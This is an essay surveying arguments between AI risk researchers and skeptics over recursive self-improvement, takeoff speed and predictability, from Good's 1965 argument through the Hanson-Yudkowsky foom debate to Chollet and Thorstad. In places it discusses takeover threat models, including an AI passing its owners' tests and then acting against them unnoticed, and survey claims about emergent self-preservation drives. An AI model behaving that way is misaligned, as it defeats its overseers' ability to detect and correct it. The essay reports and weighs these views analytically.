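# Disagreements between AI risk researchers and skeptics over recursive self-improvement and predictability

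## What is in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. This loop might cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Since 2008, people who study catastrophic risk from AI have argued with skeptics over whether such an explosion could happen and how much anyone can foresee about the systems it would produce. The two questions are linked because fast enough progress would leave little time to learn by trial how the new systems behave.

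Risk researchers think rapid self-improvement or loss of control over AI is a serious possibility, and skeptics doubt it. These usual labels are rough, because many people hold a mixture of both views. Both sides use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. "Foom" is the informal name for a very fast takeoff that starts inside one project.

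### Good's argument

The dispute stems from an argument by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good made it in one short passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
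2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and each improvement makes the next one easier faster than the remaining problems get harder.
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

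Good gave the definition and the point about design, then stated the conclusion with the word "unquestionably". He did not state step 4, which is the step skeptics attack.

Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and every machine is twice as good at design as the one before. If each new design problem is no harder than the last, the design times run 1, 1/2, 1/4 of a year and so on. That series never adds up to more than two years, so on paper an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. If each problem is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes a year and the pace never changes. If each is three times as hard, the times are 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better. Steps 1 to 3 hold in all three cases. (Economists now try to measure which case is the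 real one, with a quantity they call the returns to research effort.)

Good knew that recursive self-improvement might stall. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he allowed for a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, under which computers would be immensely useful for retrieving information but their translations, music and poetry would look uninspired. He suggested that there might be a ceiling because a brain above a certain size could run into insuperable problems of organisation, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added a bracketed note that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence, with psychical research as the main example. Apart from the example, skeptics still make a similar objection.

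Concern about control has been part of the argument for recursive self-improvement from the start. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### Four claims about AI and AI research

Talk of AI "improving itself" covers at least four claims, and people often offer evidence for one of them in support of another:

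- AI helps with AI research.
- AI does all of it.
- Progress accelerates as a result.
- The acceleration runs on to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

Both sides now agree that AI helps to build AI. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts this in the first line of his skeptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", which he distinguished from "self-improving AI" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*). By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them.

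Full automation is a much stronger claim than partial automation, because the work people still have to do limits how fast research can go. If AI instantly did work that takes up nine tenths of a project's hours, the remaining tenth would still limit the speed-up to a factor of ten. The fullest recent statement of the case for concern is Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

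A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles the pace of progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, the productivity boost has to keep growing. Chan and colleagues list four obstacles to this. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation. Some processes also take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the feedback loop could overcome all four, but call the evidence mixed and in places indirect. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a technical survey, cautions that improvement over a few generations does not establish that the process will sustain itself, because a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the wait for the next.

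AI progress might accelerate, but the acceleration could fade before it led to superintelligence. Naam estimates that even if AI did research with no human help, the self-improvement loop would be several times too weak to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong.

A skeptic can disagree with the risk researchers about speed and scale but agree with them about direction. The writer Dan Williams makes this distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), and argues that the strongest skeptical arguments apply only to speed and scale. He treats separately the claim that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived. That claim is about economies and institutions, so someone could accept all the claims about AI research and still reject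 it.

### Four senses of "predictable"

The dispute over whether advanced AI is predictable is similarly confused, because people may be asking about the pace of progress, the abilities that will appear, how a system will behave, or how a contest with it would end.

Risk researchers tend to think trends give a rough guide to the pace of progress, while skeptics tend to distrust dates extrapolated from them. Neither side has a consistently accurate record, since forecasts of both fast and slow progress have failed. In his 1962 essay, Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and three years later he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the century. The more recent misses underestimated the pace of progress. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful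 prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025.

Knowing the pace of progress is not enough to predict which abilities will appear. A smooth trend in overall performance may be little help in predicting whether the next system will be able to find flaws in software or deceive the people testing it. Risk researchers tend to stress that such abilities could appear without warning, while skeptics more often expect change to be gradual enough to watch.

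The distinction between behaviour and the outcome of a contest causes the most trouble. Risk researchers commonly say that behaviour is unpredictable in detail but the outcome is predictable, which can look like a contradiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the risk researcher who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", responds with a chess example in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He can say how a game will probably end without knowing which moves the champion Garry Kasparov will make, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes him strong enough to achieve it. A related essay, *Vingean uncertainty*, argues more generally that as a program becomes more intelligent, an observer should grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final result.

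The same reasoning applies to machines that build machines. According to *Vinge's Principle*, whoever approves the design of a more intelligent successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. In a self-improvement loop, this happens at every generation. Good also recognized the problem. After saying that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he asked who he was to guess what principles they would devise.

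Skeptics often argue the reverse. They say that because engineers build and test these systems, people can shape and check their behaviour step by step, but nobody can know the distant outcome. The chess example is weak on the question of goals. Kasparov wants to win, and the rules of chess define winning, but someone would first have to establish that a future AI would have goals opposed to ours. Risk researchers usually argue that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to gain control over its surroundings. A confident forecast of how the contest ends depends on this claim, and experts are divided about it. In Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

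### Where AI researchers stand

AI experts disagree about these risks among themselves, as well as with outside critics. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts who answered agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across all areas) is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both statements.

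*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, gives the reasons behind such answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so earlier, nine were academics, three came from other firms and two from nonprofits. The fourteen core questions covered what automated AI research would look like, whether companies would release the systems that do it or keep them for their own use, and what the risks and remedies might be. For one question, the interviewers described an intelligence explosion and asked whether the interviewee expected it or doubted parts of it.

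Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 must therefore have both ranked automation among the top risks and doubted explosive growth, so the labels "risk researcher" and "skeptic" can apply to the same person.

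Interviewees were divided most clearly by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas to overcome. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. This affects whether AI can do all of the work or only most of it.

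Interviewees also offered explanations for each other's views. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and the more skeptical interviewees added that companies have to impress investors.

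The study does not show how common each of these views is. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and ten through contacts and recommendations, and researchers who dismiss the subject were probably less willing to give an hour to an interview about it. Field alone devised the categories for the analysis, and an AI model sorted some of the answers into them. The interviews also predate the advances of 2026. They do show that informed people inside the field disagree, mostly about how far and how fast the loop would run.

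### What to ask of an exchange

Some criticism of the risk researchers concerns the way they argue. A review of the skeptical literature in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts the structure and communication of catastrophic-risk arguments as a target in its own right, alongside growth assumptions, bottlenecks and the limits of self-improvement. The same scrutiny applies to skeptics, and to the settings in which the two sides meet. Five questions help in judging an exchange:

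- Who set the agenda? The wording of a motion or an interviewer's first question can decide which of the four claims gets a hearing, and whether "predictable" keeps one meaning throughout.
- How much time did the participants have to prepare? An objection that turns on data may take days to check, and a speaker on a stage has to answer at once.
- Did anyone name a crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind about the main issue? Field and colleagues often asked their interviewees what evidence would do that, and 22 of the 25 transcripts discuss milestones or evidence of this kind. One professor's milestone was a model that could write 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct.
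- Could anyone score a claim later? A guess of 1978 can turn out wrong, and so can a probability of 2.3%. "The intelligence of man would be left far behind" has no date on it and no measure.
- Who was the audience? Eryk Salvaggio, a skeptic, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which appeared in the week of Anthropic's planned stock-market launch. The same sentence about self-improving AI can serve as a warning to a legislator and as a sales pitch to an investor.

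## Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 to 2011: one project or a whole economy

The first long argument over Good's idea began in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within the century and expected it to speed up growth enormously. But Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world combined, while Hanson thought AIs, their owners and the economy around them would speed up together, so no one project would get far ahead.

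Most of the record is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Its first three parts contain 55 blog posts: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests. The book also includes a transcript of their June 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had a practical interest in the question. According to the review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), his employer, then called the Singularity Institute, had been asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself. If Hanson was right, a team that small had little chance of succeeding.

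### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI becoming far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. The AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

Yudkowsky's reason was that an AI could work on the thing that makes it intelligent. Natural selection produced brains, but brains did not change how natural selection works, which is still through random mutations and the spread of those that help. People design things much faster than evolution does and pass on what they learn, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains. Both processes therefore had a part that their own successes could not improve. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such part, so any gain in its ability to design algorithms would immediately help it design the next one.

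Whether this loop keeps going depends on how fast improvements get harder to find, which Good's argument leaves out. Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. In the post *Hard Takeoff* he pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens as from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. A roughly constant amount of selection had kept producing large gains in intelligence. He argued that if constant effort gives steady gains, effort that grows with each gain should give accelerating ones.

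The evidence is thin. Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger as language and tools made intelligence more useful, so the effort may not have been constant. The comparison also stops at the modern human brain, and an AI improving itself past that point would search for improvements in a very different way than evolution did.

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains also led Yudkowsky to expect that AI would depend mainly on good algorithms. Human brains are about four times as large, but he thought most of the difference between the species was "almost certainly algorithmic". He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. A single project that needs so little hardware can grow without buying anything or attracting attention.

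Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the case as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can spend its thinking on better algorithms or on more and faster hardware, and it gets more thinking in return. In a toy version, each unit of improvement, put back into the work, yields k further units. A first improvement of one unit then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + ..., which comes to 2 if k is 0.5 and to 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which works the same way, but he had no measurement of k for AI.

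High returns on reinvestment do not by themselves favour one project, since a whole economy can reinvest too, so Yudkowsky also had to explain why the gains would stay with the project that made them. He argued that AI systems differed so much in design that they could hardly exchange anything. Even two AIs with the same design would end up with thoughts "written in a different language" if each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it. An improvement to one system's code would be just as hard to sell to the owner of another.

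### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them repeatedly in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about the importance of computers and about many of the details, and his team used its tools to make better tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a few key insights are not enough,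 because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is similar, a project that shuts itself off to protect its secrets loses access to most of the innovations it needs.

Hanson's second argument came from the history of economic growth. He counted no more than three occasions on which a burst of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He expected a fourth. In his March 2023 post *AI Risk, Again*, he writes that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If past trends continue, he says, sometime in the next few centuries it will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. Another jump might follow within a year or two. As support, he notes that a fully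 automated factory could already double in a few months.

These numbers imply a drastic speedup. An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by just under 5% a year, while one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Hanson objects to foom because, in the past jumps, large parts of the world sped up together. Farmers and manufacturers in many places shared in the gains, and no single village or firm got rich while everyone else stagnated.

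Hanson wrote a post listing fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap is larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller if competitors need each other's products, use the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less unequal results than earlier transitions mainly because information had become much "leakier", and he expected this to continue.

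His third argument was that most of a mind's power comes from its content, meaning everything it has learned. He therefore admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent years entering facts about the world into a database by hand.

### Where the replies met and where they missed

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and suggested several more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He said this was a large part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

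That short exchange in the comments, four days into the debate, comes very close to the central disagreement. *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, a post Yudkowsky wrote later, argues that a computer mouse may help its inventors work faster but does not make them smarter. This is a good reply to the Engelbart example, but it leaves open how much recursion would be sufficient, and Yudkowsky had no way to measure that in 2008.

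They agreed less about history. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong past events to compare with AI, and that farming in particular set "too low a standard". He preferred comparisons with the first life and the human brain, each of which took over the world. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival. So they disagreed about which past events AI would resemble, and three or four events are too few to settle that. Hanson's point about leaky information is more useful because it gives a mechanism, but it depends on AI projects leaking information too.

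On content, Hanson and Yudkowsky each made an argument that was sound but beside the point. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans outcompete animals that have been competing for millions of years longer, and he credited this to architecture. Hanson then imagined giving some humans a better mental architecture and leaving them in a forest. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has accumulated so much more knowledge. Neither example covers an AI that has a better architecture and can also read what people have written. Such an AI could need humanity's accumulated knowledge without that knowledge giving humans any protection against it.

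These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about method, which gave each man a reason to discount the other's best evidence before examining it in detail. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already yielded successful predictions, such as those of economics, because people easily mistake a story fitted to past events for one that predicted them. Yudkowsky thought a mind that redesigns itself was too new for those concepts to cover.

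### Blog posts and a stage

Arguing on a blog gave Hanson and Yudkowsky time to clear up misunderstandings that could easily have lasted through a live debate. In the first version of his list of factors, Hanson used "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's values and behaviour, and that a very powerful AI could be friendly. Hanson apologized and rewrote the sentence. Yudkowsky then endorsed the list, and Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to it.

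Nobody limited the subject of the debate, and the posts range from the origin of life to nanotechnology and the ethics of taking over the world. Near the end, Hanson was still asking what the core argument was, in a post called *What Core Argument?*.

The transcript of the Jane Street debate takes up about 60 pages of the book, and the posts take up more than 400. On stage, Hanson and Yudkowsky kept returning to "a brain in a box in a basement" and made some of the book's plainest claims. Yudkowsky said that perhaps ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and that only one or two of them might be important. But speakers cannot look anything up or revise a position overnight, and Hanson made one of his clearest concessions only when he wrote about the event afterwards, allowing that Cyc might not have enough content or might have the wrong kind.

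In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky set the agenda themselves, had as long as they liked to reply, and wrote for readers who knew the subject. These were close to ideal conditions, but the 2023 reviewer still describes looking for clear predictions in the 700 pages as "painful".

### The 2023 scorecard

The reviewer looked for claims that events since 2008 had tested, and for each one asked whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by the outcome. The table shows the results. A brain emulation, mentioned in the second row, is a detailed scan of a human brain that runs as software.

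| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, marginally | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
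| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Hardware and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Very little | A great deal | Too unclear to call |
| What kind of insights are missing? | A few big ones | Many small ones | Depends on the reading |

Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for him. The reviewer gave particular weight to computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used existing methods but ran them on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network.

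Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed several of the verdicts. One argued that researchers' time had been the real limit on progress. On this view, people in 2008 would have gained more from a copy of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, than from a shipment of modern chips. Another commenter argued that better algorithms had raised performance more than cheaper computing had. A reply gave figures for 2012 to 2020, when algorithms became about 44 times more efficient and the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. If the two effects multiply, algorithms account for a bit under a third of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. That share is substantial, though much smaller than Yudkowsky expected, and one commenter thought the factor of 44 overstated the gains from algorithms.

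The verdict on sharing drew the most protest. The reviewer had pointed out that people can merge some networks by averaging their internal numbers, called weights. Commenters answered that this works only for networks that started out the same and shared their early training, and that companies mostly train each new language model from scratch. Yudkowsky looks at least partly right that two separately trained networks can't swap thoughts. But the dispute about locality depends on whether competitors can catch up, which they can do by copying published methods or by training on the text that a rival's model produces. Hobbyists were already doing the latter with GPT-4 in 2023.

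Other commenters thought the scorecard was too favorable to Hanson because it left out what he would have said about deep learning. He admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need a lot of separately built knowledge, so a simple network that learns many skills from text should have surprised him. Yudkowsky has claimed credit on this point, and said he had argued in 2008 that humans design cars without a special brain area for it. The reviewer searched the book for this argument and could not find it.

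Yudkowsky has also cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go to a superhuman level in days without studying human games. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without human content. Later language models learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

One commenter's simpler assessment seems about right. Yudkowsky was right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson about computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

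A later review on the *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* page compares the predictions to astrology, because people still disagree about which ones came true. This is fair for the last two rows of the table, but too harsh for the rows about Cyc and computing power, where most of the disagreement is about how much the result matters. The more serious limitation is that every row concerns a side issue, so someone could be wrong on all seven and still be right about foom.

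### Hanson's later view

Hanson's position changed little after the debate. In 2019 he told an interviewer for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that innovation mostly consists of many small things. He restated his case against foom in March and April 2023. By then, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, progress in machine learning had made his focus on brain emulations less relevant, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over arguing for gradual change.

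In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson calls foom logically possible and sets out what it would require. One venture must find an extremely powerful innovation and stop everyone else from using it. Its system must be better than its rivals in nearly all important areas, manage huge internal coordination problems, and have goals and plans of its own. For this to end in catastrophe, the system must also pass its owners' tests and then start acting against their wishes, without anyone noticing in time. *What are reasonable AI fears*, from April, adds that single advances are rarely very large, technologies rarely improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies rarely stay secret for long.

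A list of conditions like this makes foom look very unlikely if the conditions are independent. A commenter on the April piece noted that the first two rarities are probably correlated, since an AI able to improve itself could advance quickly and broadly at once. In a similar exchange under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one participant objected that an AI's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Another answered that no superintelligence is needed, because developers do not know what their models can do before, during or for some time after training.

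### The same questions in 2026

As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems are very large networks that companies train with enormous computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of broadly similar strength, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. No project has a large lead, and nobody has come close to running a human-level mind on a desktop from 1996. Hanson's views on hardware and on whether improvements spread between projects look stronger than they did in 2023.

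Hanson's predictions about timing look worse. Brain emulation is still remote, while AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures, so "at least a century" was a bad guess. In 2023 he could also reassure readers that chatbots were especially unlike the broadly capable, self-improving agents that people feared. That is less reassuring now that models work as agents and do some AI research.

The feedback loop that Yudkowsky described has started, though he did not expect it to run inside large companies that depend on chip suppliers, investors and paying customers. It is also more concentrated than the economy-wide speedup Hanson pictured, because only a few companies lead the field and they use their strongest models internally before anyone else can.

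Hanson's 2008 list of factors suggests watching the gap between the first company and the second. It should widen if AI-driven research makes each lead easier to extend and the companies keep their methods secret. If methods keep leaking, the whole group should speed up and stay close together.

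## Chollet, Thorstad and the essays against an intelligence explosion

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether self-improvement would stay inside one project. It might also slow to a stop, and whether it does depends on the step Good left unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers made this step an explicit premise, and philosophers have argued about his version ever since.

### Chalmers's premise

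Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that people will build AI of at least human level within centuries. He argued that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that within further decades AI will be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He made every step conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop.

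The last step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its ability to design other intelligent systems grows in proportion. If each machine can make a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

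Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to attack, and he defended it in a few lines. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He also admitted that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, since if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

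If every generation takes as long as the last, even proportional gains produce only ordinary exponential growth, not an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generations also get shorter fast enough. Chalmers expected faster hardware to meet this condition.

He did not think the argument had to assume that intelligence is a single thing. Programming ability would be enough, if better programmers can build still better ones and if other abilities that people care about improve along with it. This protects his argument against a common objection, which François Chollet made the centre of his essay seven years later.

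### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. The title originally had "impossibility" instead of "implausibility". Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

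Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence only makes sense relative to a particular problem, and that humans are specialized in being human just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds with no patterns, but our world has patterns. His example is a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next throw a probability of heads of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. A method that always gives 73% is perfect for one coin and bad for most others, while Laplace's rule gives a good estimate for almost any coin within a few hundred throws. A person can also notice that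 heads and tails are alternating, which the rule can't detect. So in a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. This reply succeeds, and the theorem puts no useful limit on AI.

Chollet also argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in tools, language and culture. He noted that children who grow up without human contact do not develop human intelligence, and that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. He therefore thought a superhuman brain in modern society would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

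The inference from IQ is the weakest part of the essay. Yudkowsky pointed out that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what a machine with a hundred times the capacity or a million times the speed could do. Similarly, nobody could have predicted from the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee whether humans would reach the Moon.

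His reply about culture only half succeeds. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in three days. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, and nobody has a perfect simulator for medicine or running a company. Later language models did learn from human culture, as Chollet would have expected. They also absorbed far more of it than any person could, which undermines Chollet's conclusion that culture would limit a single AI to the level of a smart human.

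Chollet also argued that no individual could build an AI greater than itself, because only a civilization can do that. Yudkowsky answered with a game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum. The game is a poor comparison for research, since a crowd choosing one chess move can't divide up the work the way laboratories do. A better answer is that the owner of one capable AI can run many copies of it, so the AI doesn't have to work alone.

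Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had data on whether human brains slow down AI research. Chollet said brains had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined researchers thinking a thousand times faster and guessed that progress might be only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Economists now treat how much that waiting would slow progress as one of the main unknowns.

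The strongest part of Chollet's essay is about science, which he considered perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Discoveries help scientists make more discoveries, and the resources going into science have grown exponentially. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He argued that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. In science, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

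Chollet then went too far and claimed that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". Yudkowsky refuted this by pointing to world GDP, which has grown exponentially. But he broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science. He blamed bureaucracy and said people were mostly doing science wrong, "but that would be a much longer discussion". Chollet's argument is stronger here. If exponentially growing effort has produced only steady progress, a self-improving AI would have to increase its own effort exponentially to keep up the same pace. It might do so, but Yudkowsky did not show that it would.

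Yudkowsky's most useful general point is about what he called the harmless supernova fallacy. A supernova is not infinitely hot, but a flame-resistant suit won't save anyone standing near it. Likewise, proving that an AI needs some experience, or that its growth must end somewhere, does not prove that the limit is low. Chollet makes this mistake in several of his arguments. Pointing it out does not prove that the limit is high, and Yudkowsky said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion.

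### Chollet since 2017

Chollet maintained his argument about bottlenecks in a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said it typically does not lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation.

His emphasis on generality has changed more. He designed ARC, a series of tests of how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. In a 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Chollet described the first ARC test as the most basic possible assessment of "fluid intelligence", and said that a system that failed it could barely adapt to unfamiliar situations. He thinks progress from simply making models larger has ended, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. By March 2026, when Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*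 came out, he was launching a third ARC test and working on general intelligence himself.

Chollet wrote in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and he is now trying to build it. This isn't a contradiction, because he now means efficiency at learning new things, not equal ability at every conceivable problem. But this sense of "general" is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he ranked methods from less to more general.

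### Thorstad's case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI may approach the human level, which lets him avoid the dispute about what intelligence is. He attacks only the assumptions about how AI's intelligence would grow.

Thorstad attacks a strong hypothesis, which requires growth to keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase, so defenders usually assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Thorstad notes that such curves have misled people before. A 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite in 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

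**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every two years, rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard for them to make.

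The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. They cover about 21 doublings in 43 years, so each doubling took only around 15% more effort than the one before. If AI programs did the research and every doubling let twice as many of them run, their effort would grow much faster than the difficulty, and progress would accelerate. Thorstad shows that returns diminish, but he doesn't show that they diminish steeply enough to prevent an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states formally how steep they would have to be.

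Growth in computing hardware depends on mining materials, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad argues that a single process that resists acceleration can slow down the whole loop. He is right, but a slowed loop may still be fast. If a tenth of the work resists automation, progress can speed up at most tenfold, which would still allow a decade of progress in about a year. That would be alarming even though it falls far short of the singularity Thorstad argues against.

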